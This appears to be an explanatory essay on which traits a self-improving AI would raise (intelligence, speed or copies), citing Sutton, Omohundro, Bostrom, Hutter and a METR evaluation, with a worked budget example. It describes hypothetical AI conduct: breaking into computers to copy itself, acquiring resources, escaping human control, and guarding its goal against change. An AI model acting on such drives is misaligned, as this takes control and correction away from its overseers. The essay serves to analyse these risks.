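For many years, researchers tried to build particular kinds of knowledge into their systems, such as the rules of grammar. These methods kept performing worse than general ones that used more computing power and data, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the Bitter Lesson. As Alexander tells it, OpenAI bet on the general approach and succeeded. The same training improved both translation and programming, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them.

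More recent training is more selective about which traits it improves. Ord notes that much of the latest progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. This favours mathematics and software over abilities that are hard to check, such as writing a good novel. Developers then improve some traits because they can measure them, even if other traits would be more valuable.

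Tests also influence which traits improve. Suppose two companies are each choosing between the same two versions of a model. One version scores 80 on research tasks and 60 on conversation, while the other scores 70 and 75. A company that counts only research will keep the first version, and one that counts both equally will keep the second. After ten rounds of keeping the version each considers better, the two companies could have very different models.

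Developers have a particular reason to select for skill at AI research, because it makes their work cheaper and faster. Anthropic, for example, tracks how much of its research Claude does and tests how well each model can speed up training code. If companies reward that skill, they strengthen the trait that Good's argument depends on. They could do so without deciding to start an intelligence explosion, since each would gain from a better research assistant.

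Outsiders also watch for this skill as a danger. METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for the risk that such models could automate AI research or spread copies of themselves out of human control. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, so the evaluation was not fully independent. A company or regulator that took such evaluations seriously could hold back a model's research ability while its other abilities improved.

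Some customers, such as those who use AI to answer thousands of routine emails, may prefer a cheap, fast model to a more intelligent one. A company that earns most of its money from such customers has good reason to use its next efficiency gain to make its model faster or run more copies, rather than to make it more intelligent.

### What a system with a goal would choose

A system that pursued a goal and controlled its own development might choose to improve different traits than its developers would. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any such system would have reason to improve itself, because an improvement helps with everything the system does afterwards. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom similarly listed cognitive enhancement among the things useful for almost any final goal, because a better reasoner makes better decisions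 about how to reach it.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments explain why a system might try to become more intelligent even if nobody had told it to and it placed no value on intelligence itself. But neither argument singles out intelligence. Omohundro began with a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers took special care, would break into other computers to copy itself and try to acquire resources. Bostrom's list also includes better technology and more resources. Both arguments show that many traits are useful for almost any goal, but not which of them a system should raise first.

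Which trait a self-improving system would improve depends on its goal and on what it already has. A system trying to calculate as many digits of π as possible would gain most from more processors and memory, since mathematicians already know very efficient methods. Better reasoning would probably help more if the goal were a proof that no mathematician has been able to find. Watching 10,000 security cameras for signs of fire takes many copies of a fairly simple program. A system built to make as many bridges as possible will soon need more steel.

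Bostrom recognised some of these limits. He noted that an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and that an agent may prefer less intelligence if having more would take too many resources. In his book *Superintelligence*, he expected a system to value cognitive enhancement especially highly if it could become the first superintelligence and so shape the whole future. That is a powerful reason for a system to improve its intelligence, but it applies only where greater intelligence would bring such a decisive advantage.

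Omohundro's paper also contains a reason for a self-improving system to prefer speed and copies over greater intelligence. He argued that systems would protect their goals from change, since a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one. A faster processor runs the same program, and an exact copy starts with the same goal. Training a more intelligent successor is riskier, because training can change the goal.

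Suppose a system could build a successor that would achieve three times as much as it does, but with only a 50% chance of keeping the system's goal. If a successor with a different goal would achieve nothing towards the original one, the successor is worth 1.5 times as much as the present system on average. If two copies of the present system would together achieve 1.8 times as much with no such risk, making a copy is the better choice. At a 90% chance of keeping the goal, the successor would be worth 2.7 times as much, and the system should build it. A system that couldn't reliably pass its goal on to a more intelligent successor might therefore become faster and more numerous for a long time before it became more intelligent.

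Hutter describes a similar choice on a much larger scale. A society of AI programs could get more computing power by turning a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, or by turning ever more matter into computers of the same kind. The first method stops when the computers are as efficient as physics allows, and the second when the programs have used all the matter they can reach. Hutter expects the balance between the two to depend on outside constraints, and remarks that expansion usually takes the easiest path.

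### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a self-improving system has £8 million to spend on getting as much research done as possible. Each upgrade costs £1 million and either improves its reasoning, makes it faster or adds more copies. Each raises its output by the percentage in the table.

| Upgrade of that type | Better reasoning | Faster processing | More copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 30% | 20% |
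| Second | 24% | 15% | 18% |
| Third | 12% | 7.5% | 16% |
| Fourth | 6% | 3.75% | 14% |

The returns to reasoning and speed halve each time, perhaps because the system runs out of good training data and has to wait for experiments to finish. The returns to copies start lower but fall more slowly, by two percentage points each time.

The system should always buy whichever upgrade offers the largest increase. It first buys better reasoning, which gives a 48% increase, then faster processing (30%) and better reasoning again (24%). Copies then offer the most, so it buys three lots (20%, 18% and 16%). It spends the last £2 million on a second speed upgrade (15%) and a fourth lot of copies (14%).

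If the increases multiply, the system produces about 5.1 times its original output. The next table compares this with spending the whole budget on one trait, assuming returns keep falling in the same way.

| How the system spends £8 million | Final output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| All on faster processing | 1.7 times |
| All on better reasoning | 2.3 times |
| All on more copies | 2.6 times |
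| Whichever upgrade offers most each time | 5.1 times |

Better reasoning was the best first improvement, but a system that improved only its reasoning would finish behind one that only added copies. The mixed plan does about twice as well as either. The system has reason to improve a trait only as far as doing so helps the research. Ord similarly presumes that the best path for the labour explosion would combine greater efficiency with greater intelligence.

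The numbers in the example are invented, and different numbers would change the order of improvements. A new training method might make the next improvement in reasoning worth 48% again, and the system should then go back to improving its reasoning. If the price of chips doubled, copies would become a worse buy. Even if the system bought mostly copies for a while, it might still become more intelligent later.

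The example also leaves out purchases that make later ones cheaper. Suppose the system can spend £1 million on learning to design better upgrades. This doesn't directly raise its research output, but it cuts the price of every later upgrade by 30%. The remaining £7 million buys ten upgrades instead of eight, and output rises to about 6.4 times its original level.

Design ability would have looked worthless if judged by the table's figures for immediate output. Improving it is worthwhile only because the system still has many purchases to make. With a budget of £2 million, the same investment in design ability would leave enough for one upgrade instead of two, and output would reach 1.48 times its original level instead of 1.92. A system with a long future and a large budget therefore has good reason to improve its design ability early, while one that needs results soon should buy the extra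 processors.
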